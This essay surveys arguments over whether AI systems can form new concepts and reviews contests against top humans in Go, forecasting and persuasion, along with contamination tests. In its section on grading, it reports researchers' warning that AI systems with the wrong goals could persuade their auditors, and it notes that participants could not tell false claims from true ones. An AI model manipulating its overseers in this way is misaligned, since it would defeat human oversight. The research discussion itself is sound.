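Growth models of AI research assume that AI systems doing research keep finding something new. Critics doubt this because they think LLMs merely recombine what people have already written. In one sense, every English sentence recombines known words, including those in *On the Origin of Species*. The critics mean that LLMs can rearrange ideas they learned from people but can't produce an idea of a kind that people don't already have. Only this stronger limitation, if real, would keep AGI from developing into ASI.

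Building new concepts only from existing ones does not in itself limit what a system can express. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) shows this in a reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who claimed that people cannot learn even complex concepts. One of its examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every case. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. If a program that discovers physical laws is possible, some arrangement of black and white cells implements it. The difficulty is finding that arrangement among the countless useless ones.

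### Three grades of novelty

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds in *The Creative Mind* (1990). These kinds correspond roughly to the three grades of novelty in research.

| Grade | Example from astronomy | Boden's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | Attaching a camera to a telescope | Combinational: joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way |
| New result | Calculating from Newton's laws where an unseen planet must be | Exploratory: searching a space of ideas whose rules are fixed |
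| New concept | Treating gravity as the curvature of space and time | Transformational: changing the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible |

The match is loose because a research result must be true as well as new, while exploratory creativity, such as painting a new landscape in the style of Monet, need not establish anything.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which grade a problem requires. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by calculating the position of an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit was irregular too, so astronomers tried the same method and proposed a planet near the Sun, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, later explained Mercury's orbit.

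According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), which draws on Immanuel Kant, a new concept compresses known patterns and also makes it possible to think of new ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, illustrates the difference with the board game Go in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). DeepMind's program AlphaGo found a strategy in 2016 that no human expert had expected, but Hassabis would be more impressed by a system that could invent a game as elegant as Go.

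### The abstraction barrier

In an early sceptical argument, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions. Both papers predate the training of LLMs by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the parrot comparison fits later systems less well.

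Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, makes a more general argument, based on what a computation is. A voltage in a chip counts as a 1 or a 0 only because someone decided it does. An abacus and a phone can do the same sum, so the sum must be a description that fits both, rather than the physics of either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that such a description needs a "mapmaker" to decide which physical differences matter. Lerchner holds that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to the world in this way. If he is right, a computer could manipulate the symbols that people have drawn from the world, but it couldn't draw new ones.

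Genewein and colleagues hypothesize an abstraction barrier that would keep systems trained mainly on the products of human thought within human concepts. Such a system might look superhuman only because of its speed and memory. The researchers also suggest that models saturate benchmarks quickly because they are mastering knowledge that humans have already defined and can check, and that progress beyond it may be slower.

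The hypothesis is weaker than the argument behind it. If the trouble is the training data, developers could overcome it by letting systems learn from sensors and experiments, as Genewein and colleagues propose. If only an experiencing mind can form concepts, sensors won't help a machine that has no experiences. But *From Maps to Metabolism* explains that Lerchner is mainly disputing the claim that AI systems can be conscious, and consciousness may not be necessary for useful concepts. Networks trained on images come to respond to edges and textures that nobody labelled for them, and these categories help the networks make predictions even if nothing experiences them. *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural* (2022) reaches Lerchner's conclusion from Thomas Aquinas's view that the human intellect is immaterial, so its argument will persuade only readers who accept that view.

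### A model that has read nothing after Newton's predecessors

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that includes only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

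The example combines two obstacles, because the model would lack the later measurements as well as the later concepts. Nothing written in 1680 mentions the observations that led physicists to quantum mechanics, so a human genius locked in a library of that date would fail too. It would be fairer to ask whether the model could reach Newton's own theory of gravitation. Part of the way is short. Kepler had found that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. Huygens had published the law for motion in a circle, which gives a body moving at speed v an acceleration of v²/r towards the centre. Since a planet in a circular orbit travels 2πr in time T,

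acceleration = v²/r = 4π²r / T², which is proportional to r / r³ = 1/r².

The Sun's pull therefore weakens with the square of the distance. Edmond Halley found this in much the same way in 1684, three years before Newton's *Principia* appeared. An LLM that can do algebra could plausibly do the same, and this would count as a new result.

Newton's larger step was to identify the force that holds the Moon in orbit with the one that makes an apple fall. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, so under an inverse-square law its acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller, which agrees with its orbit. This check takes only a few lines of calculation, so an AI system that can generate many such ideas and test each one may not need Newton's insight, provided the right idea is among those it generates.

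### Whether a model could have discovered general relativity

Hassabis proposes a test with a later date: train a system on knowledge up to 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says the answer for now is "clearly no".

Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that LLMs can't do the kind of abduction that invention in science requires. Abduction, a term he takes from the philosopher Charles Peirce, means inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation. Peirce separated it from induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and deduction, which applies a known rule to a case. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction.

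Zahavy's main example is general relativity, because almost no data required a new theory of gravity. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Einstein began by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity while falling. This led him to the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small enough region. Zahavy suggests that AI systems would need *world models*, simulated environments in which they can act, so that they could cut the cable of an imaginary lift and observe the result.

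He concedes that a current LLM that started from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann discarded nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed that these didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

That concession affects Hassabis's test. Einstein published an early version of the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article, so a model trained on everything up to 1910 could have read it, and much of the remaining work would be deduction. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether a model can form the concept. Failure would also be weaker evidence than success, since almost every physicist alive at the time would have failed.

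Zahavy's diagnosis is also open to doubt. Everyone knows how falling feels, and physicists had known for centuries that all bodies fall alike, but it took Einstein to draw the conclusion. Physical experience is therefore not enough, and it may not be necessary either. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could notice that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, conflicts with the theory of electromagnetic fields. A system can also treat a contradiction between two theories as an error and try to remove it, even if every measurement agrees with both.

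### Generalising into a new dimension

Toby Ord offers a mathematical picture of this kind of leap. In machine learning, people often say that a model can interpolate between its examples but is poor at extrapolating beyond them. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, adds a third way to generalise. Take a set of data points and a new point x, and try to write x as a weighted sum of the data points with weights that add up to 1:

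- *Interpolation*: this is possible with no negative weights, so x lies between the data points.
- *Extrapolation*: this is possible only with some negative weights, so x lies beyond the data points but in a direction that they already span.
- *Hyperpolation*: no weights work, so x lies in a dimension in which the data don't vary at all.

If all the data lie on a line across a sheet of paper, hyperpolation means predicting values elsewhere on the sheet. This sounds hopeless, but Ord gives examples where it works. Suppose scientists observe a wave along a line and find that it follows

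f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

The number 400 in cos(√(x² + 400)) looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a circular ripple spreading from a centre. The original wave is the slice of this ripple at a distance of 20 from the centre, and the whole ripple is simpler than the slice. Similarly, someone who sees a curved patch of lamplight on a wall can infer a cone of light filling the room. Ord connects current AI systems' lack of fundamental creativity to their limited ability to make such inferences.

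A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects that Ord's cases work only because each curve happens to be a slice of something simpler. For an arbitrary curve, the only general method may be to assume that nothing changes in the new direction, which isn't very informative. Ord accepts that the problem has no unique solution, but says that interpolation and extrapolation don't either, and that people also rely on a preference for simple answers there.

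The ripple example also weakens the case for a barrier. A programmer could automate turning an unexplained constant into a variable and checking whether the formula gets simpler. A computer can therefore hyperpolate, and Ord's claim is better read as describing what today's networks tend to do. Nobody knows whether every major scientific concept brings such a neat simplification.

### Doubts about originality in language models

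In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram Demski, AI risk researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the thinker worked it out rather than copied it, so someone who reinvents the wheel has an originary idea that isn't new to the world. He argues that children work out for themselves what a chair is and only then attach the word to it, whereas LLMs get the concept from text in which people have already done that work. He doubts that steady progress on familiar tasks justifies a forecast about the ability to form originary ideas.

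Demski agreed with some of the evidence. He could discuss category theory, a branch of mathematics, with an LLM as if it were an interactive textbook, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the material in a slightly unusual way. AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open problems, so his observation no longer shows that they can't reach new results, and it was never evidence about new concepts in particular.

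Steven Byrnes holds in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that LLMs lack. He points to the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning algorithm. Without being redesigned, it has produced farming, science and computers, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He notes that current AI systems cannot found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, as groups of people can. The brain shows that a better algorithm than today's is possible, but not that LLMs can't reach the same abilities by another route. Byrnes believes they can't, but says he is stating that belief without defending it.

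### Replies to the sceptics

Demski argues that human text no longer limits models, because they now also learn from programs that check their answers. Demski adds that LLMs can sometimes find a rule that nobody stated. In one experiment, models that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code.

AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, is the strongest evidence that training can yield new concepts. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have and developed a way of teaching them to grandmasters. So a system can form useful concepts that nobody gave it, at least in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. Zahavy anticipates this example and replies that Einstein had to invent new rules, whereas variations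 in chess stay within the existing ones. In Boden's terms, AlphaZero explored a conceptual space further than any human had but didn't transform it.

Another reply is that the barrier is real but doesn't matter much. Since researchers seldom form new concepts, a system that never did so could still do most of their work and keep progress in AI research compounding. The barrier is a stronger objection to the possibility of ASI, which would also have to solve the rare problems that need a new concept.

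Genewein and colleagues suggest that a barrier might limit each individual system but not a group of them. If a single system has no chance of forming a new concept, though, more copies don't help unless the group works differently from its members. Human science gives some support for such a difference, because several people can each contribute part of a concept that none of them had as a whole.

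### Finding a successor to language models

If the present method can't form new concepts, researchers may find one that can. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even this would be no reason to expect a long wait. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years will probably last about another a. The probability that its successor arrives within t years is then

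t / (a + t).

LLMs and the transformer design behind them are nine years old, so Alexander estimates a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the corresponding figures are 16 years and about five. He thinks the growing number of AI researchers, and help from AI itself, will shorten the wait. He also expects companies to try the many proposals they already have as soon as scaling stops working.

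The rule assumes that one such advance is enough. A participant in Demski and Benson-Tilsen's debate compared the situation to whack-a-mole, in which a new problem appears whenever someone solves the last one. Demski answered that researchers who fail to achieve a capability can try again.

Byrnes doubts that LLMs would find the successor, though he expects them to be useful tools in the search, as earlier programming libraries were. If LLMs can't form new concepts, it does seem odd to count on them for the missing one. They could still write the code, run the trials and test human proposals far faster than people can. This would shorten the search if testing takes most of the time, but would help much less if most of the time goes into having the right idea.

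### Whether building on self-made concepts is a threshold

Some writers on AI risk think that AI systems would gain the ability to form concepts at a sharp threshold. Until then, a system would depend on outside correction, such as training signals or the results of trial and error, whenever it met something unfamiliar. After that, it could build each new concept on the last by itself, and so develop a whole new field of science.

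Others accept that a system either can or cannot do it at all, but expect the underlying skills to grow gradually. They also point out that feedback loops already exist, since better AI helps researchers build better AI, and they see no reason why the new loop should be much stronger.

Both sides may be describing the same process. For example, suppose that opening a new field takes 20 steps, each built on the one before, and that a system gets each step right with probability p. Without outside correction, it gets all 20 steps right with probability p²⁰.

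| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent |

A modest, gradual improvement in the success rate of each step takes the system from almost always failing the whole task to usually completing it, which would look like a sudden jump from the outside. The effect disappears if a reliable check follows every step, because the system can then retry a failed step instead of failing the task. At 80 per cent per step, it would need about 25 attempts to complete 20 steps. A sudden jump is therefore more likely in fields where nobody can check the intermediate steps, such as much of theoretical science, than in programming.

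The strength of the new loop also depends on how much existing data can still reveal. If scientists have already collected enough evidence to settle many open questions, a system that could build its own concepts could advance as fast as it could reason. Protein structures are an encouraging case. Hassabis recounts that about 150,000 known structures were just enough to train the program AlphaFold, and that his team then used it to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. But biologists had spent 30 to 40 years in the laboratory determining those 150,000 structures, and AlphaFold produced new results rather than new concepts.

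### What each view predicts for the interval

If the barrier is real and systems have to form concepts from contact with the physical world, the speed of experiments limits their progress. An AI system could propose new laws of nature quickly, but Genewein and colleagues point out that confirming them takes as long as the physical, chemical or biological processes involved. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers needed a total eclipse to test his prediction that the Sun bends starlight, and first confirmed it in 1919. Physicists didn't directly detect gravitational waves, which the theory also predicts, until 2015. Delays like these could stretch the interval between AGI and ASI to decades in some sciences, however many chips companies built.

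If there is no barrier, the speed of progress depends on the supply of computing power and the growth of software efficiency. The growth models then apply, and they estimate an interval of one to two and a half years from an expert-level start if hardware keeps growing at its recent rate.

Byrnes is very sceptical about LLMs but still believes that AGI and ASI would arrive almost together. He expects AGI to take longer than most LLM researchers do, probably 5 to 25 years, because he thinks it needs a different algorithm. Once that algorithm does anything impressive, he thinks perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work will separate it from ASI. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that developers could combine the new algorithm with LLMs, which would make the transition smoother, and that LLMs took many years to develop even though a 30-page guide could explain them.

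Whether the barrier to forming new concepts would come before or after AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Hassabis requires an AGI to have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including the ability to make leaps like Einstein's. By that standard, the barrier would delay AGI. By Genewein's median-level standard, a system could be AGI without ever forming a new concept, and the barrier would come between AGI and ASI.

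## Experiments that compare AI systems with the best humans

Theory suggests a ceiling at the human level is unlikely, but it doesn't establish how far above that level AI systems can go. Contests between AI systems and the best humans measure this for particular tasks. AI systems are far better than the best humans at board games and somewhat better at text-based persuasion. In forecasting, they have caught up with top humans but not clearly passed them.

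### Chess and Go

DeepMind's program AlphaZero (2017) started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network estimated who would win and which moves were worth examining. The program used these estimates to search ahead through the most promising continuations, chose a move, and kept playing against itself until the game ended. A training algorithm then adjusted the network so that its initial estimates for each position came closer to the results of the search and the outcome of the game. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better targets to learn from.

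After about four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a chess program that no human could beat. When training ended after nine hours, the two programs played 1,000 games, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. The short training time understates how much AlphaZero practised, because thousands of specialised chips had produced 44 million practice games. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would complete about 180,000, so AlphaZero had roughly 240 lifetimes of practice.

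Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in the same way, owed its advantage over professionals to look-ahead. DeepMind measured its strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of winning of about ten to one. The program reached 5,185 points with look-ahead. Without it, the network played the move that looked best at first sight and reached 3,055, slightly less than the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. The network alone therefore played at roughly professional level.

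DeepMind also trained a copy of the network on the games of human experts. This copy predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network, but lost to it at Go once the self-taught network had trained for a day.

Professional Go players' moves provide separate evidence about the human ceiling. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

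Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the same improvement in about 750,000 moves. It was largest early in the game, when players can use what they have memorised from a program, and younger players gained most. Copying Go programs should be a real improvement because the programs win, although a measure based on such a program also favours players who copy them.

People have played Go for more than 2,000 years, and its professionals had seemed to stop improving, but they could still learn better ways to play that they had not discovered. A long plateau among human experts is therefore weak evidence that a task has no room for improvement.

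Superhuman systems can also have weaknesses that people can exploit. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for such weaknesses.

Games are also unusually easy to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop of practice and better data. The cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

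### The prediction of small gains

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI far outperforms humans at chess mainly because humans are slow, and that speed matters little in most real work. In many other tasks, they expect the remaining error to be *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance and no skill can remove it. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

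Some forecasting error is irreducible for a given body of evidence. Suppose that, on the available evidence, each of many events has a 70 per cent chance of happening. If we score forecasts by the square of their error, a forecaster who always says 70 per cent averages 0.21, and one who always says 60 per cent averages 0.22. Nobody can expect to average less than 0.21 without further evidence, so even a perfect forecaster would barely beat a good one. But a forecaster who finds a document that the others missed might be able to say 95 per cent. AI systems can read far more than people can, so they may be able to reduce the error in this way.

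### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly tests AI systems, or "bots", against its Pros, human forecasters chosen for their track record. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes a round in which ten Pros answered 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. Metaculus chose the ten best of 173 bots by their results on other questions, then combined the forecasts within each team. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it together, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

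For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the actual outcome / probability the Pros gave to it).

A score of zero means a tie. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1 per cent less.

| Round | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
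|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the Pros were still ahead in the summer, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten Pros ranked above every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the ten best bots, so adding weaker forecasters lowered the score.

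These rounds are too small to detect a narrow lead. Judging by how much scores varied between questions in the spring, Metaculus would need about 800 questions, instead of 99, to confirm a real gap of 1.25 points.

A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on later questions. It planned to collect new human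 forecasts in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to this old baseline and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better. The Metaculus rounds avoid both problems and also end close to a tie. *Not So Fast* also objects that AI systems may just copy the market. In an earlier test, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the model had seen. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome.

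*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether each ForecastBench entrant with enough settled market questions could beat the market prices it was given. By August 2026, none had done so reliably, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The best humans and the best machines both seem to do no better than the market, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But the reason may only be that market prices already contain most of what public information can reveal.

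Some results suggest that AI can forecast better than the best humans. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* also reports that the company FutureSearch had made 6 per cent since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A few months of profit could be luck, and bettors who lose get little publicity. The Cup is open to anyone, and its winner is partly lucky. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such successes to exhibition matches.

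The same forecaster thinks AI's advantage is speed and capacity, and that its judgement is generally worse than a human's. An LLM can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Human forecasters often rely on judgement when analysis would take too long, and a machine needs to do so less often. Top forecasters also use AI to find information, so "human" results may already include some machine help.

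*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their predictions on forecasting and persuasion among those that have been refuted or soon will be. That is premature for forecasting. The bots have caught up with a team of Pros, which is consistent with the prediction, but a clear lead would refute it. The bots' scores rose rapidly from −20 to about zero, so such a lead is plausible, but the scores could also level off there.

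Nearly all these questions are also short-term and ask only whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) notes that policymakers more often need to know how one event would change the chances of another. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

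### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison in persuasion. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 written conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table gives the shift in their ratings compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

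| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift they achieved (points) | Further lead of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

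The humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for everyone except the ordinary workers, and the debaters chose the issues themselves. Even so, none of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

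The AI systems' advantage came from the volume of text they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it argued about as well as a champion debater. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion.

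The humans had ample time to prepare, but not the same tools as the AI during the conversation. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. All conversations were in writing and between strangers, so experienced negotiators meeting face to face, or friends, might do better. Five to ten months later, the humans' effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points.

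The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who talked with an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, while those who talked with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity gave 6.6 pence more.

These results don't strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed a similar test, in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. However, their reason for the prediction, that trained humans are already close to the limit of persuasion, looks weaker now that a system has moved opinions one and a half times as far as elite debaters did just by making more claims. Whether the same holds for harmful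 requests remains untested.

### Grading work that is better than human

In all these contests, nobody had to judge the quality of the work. The rules of chess determine who won, events settle the forecasts, and participants' own ratings and donations measure how much they were persuaded. Such tests can show that a task has no ceiling at the human level, as they have for chess, Go and written persuasion. Most professional work can't be scored this way. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal filings, where there is no single correct answer and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. They think benchmarks tend to miss this kind of work because it is hard to measure.

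A test can penalise superhuman ability when humans write the answer key. Suppose experts write the key for an exam and get 90 per cent of the answers right. A system that makes the same mistakes as the experts scores 100 per cent, while a perfect system scores 90 per cent, and nobody could tell from the scores that the second system is better.

Something similar nearly happened in Go. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators at first took it for a mistake, and a panel grading each move might have marked it down, but AlphaGo won the game.

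The persuasion study also suggests that human graders are easy to mislead. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learnt a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people who audit them. However, the participants were not experts, and nobody was there to point out the false claims. Some AI safety researchers propose debates in which two AI systems attack each other's arguments, to help a human judge spot such errors.

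Some superhuman work is hard to produce but easy to check. A computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. According to Zvi, in *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, a person would need about 23 years to read the first version and five weeks to read the second. A computer can confirm either version, provided that people make sure the formal statement matches what they mean, but this check doesn't show whether the proof contains an idea worth learning.

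Where no such check exists, developers can compare systems by what happens when people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building the application and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. Real-world results can show that a drug works or that a factory produces more, but they may take years, and it is hard to separate the system's contribution from everything else that changed.

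Testing directly for ASI by Genewein's standard would be even harder. The largest human team in these contests had ten members, and nobody could afford to run the decade-long expert project that an ASI has to outperform. Any claim of ASI would therefore have to rest on results that people can verify without running that comparison, and on an estimate of how long human experts would have needed to produce them.

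## Controlled tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems

A contest against the best humans measures how well an AI system performs, but not whether it worked out its solutions or had seen the same problems in its training data. The difference matters for the gap between AGI and ASI, because recall can bring a system up to what people already know but not beyond it. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data *contamination*, and they have three main ways to control for it.

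The simplest controlled test uses a hidden test set, a collection of new problems that the designers never publish. Developers can still train on similar problems. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that sets coloured-grid puzzles for AI systems, gives models the colours as numbers without saying which number stands for which colour. One model still named the right colours in its reasoning, so it had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

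Researchers can also alter a known problem so that the memorised answer is wrong or hard to recognise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a small OpenAI model had to identify which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. Three of the five cases came from the history of science. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent, no better than guessing, with neutral labels. It still always recognised Einstein's relativity, because the formula revealed which case it was.

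The third way is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and then ask it for something people discovered later. A cheaper variant compares a finished model's results on papers published before and after its training cutoff. *InquiTree* (2026) found that AI agents did worse on the later papers, though training cutoff dates are sometimes only estimates.

### Findings of brittleness from 2023 to 2025

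*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks with one rule changed. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary base 10 but 100 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and much worse in base 9. Accuracy fell across the altered tasks but usually stayed above chance, so the models had learned partly general methods. People also find base 9 harder, but someone who understands addition can get it right with enough time.

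Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote school mathematics problems with new names and numbers for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis in a counting problem were smaller than average, lowered scores more, by about 65 percentage points for the weakest model and 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that chance could explain many of the smaller differences, and that some of the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

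*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with few disks and failed almost completely at around ten, even when the instructions included the algorithm.

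Alex Lawsen replied that the experiment partly measured how much the models could write. At ten tokens a move, the 8,191 moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi would exceed the models' 64,000-token limit. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same paper had no solution, so the models were marked down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Several models could write a short program that solves a 15-disk tower, but textbooks contain that program, so the models may have recalled it. The length limit also doesn't explain failures at ten disks, which need only 1,023 moves.

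Small errors might explain why models fail on long puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time completes the 1,023 moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake in only 36 per cent of attempts. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) reduced such errors by splitting a 20-disk puzzle into single moves and having copies of a small model vote on each one. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They had told it how to choose the next move, so the test demonstrated reliable execution of a method rather than discovery of one.

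Newer models still had trouble when researchers changed the laws of physics. In a 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to find the laws of an unfamiliar world, state them, make predictions and review the result. They passed in 6 of 15 runs in a world where force equals mass times velocity, and in 6 of 15 under Aristotle's mechanics. They failed every run in a world with four altered areas of physics. These models predate the largest gains on the ARC-AGI tests, so the result may already be out of date.

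### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, who also argued against an intelligence explosion, designed a test that depends as little as possible on what the solver already knows. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected that skill alone says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. In simplified form, a system's credit for one task is

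skill reached × difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. The difficulty of generalisation is high when the task differs greatly from anything the system has practised. By this measure, AlphaZero's millions of practice games count heavily against its chess skill.

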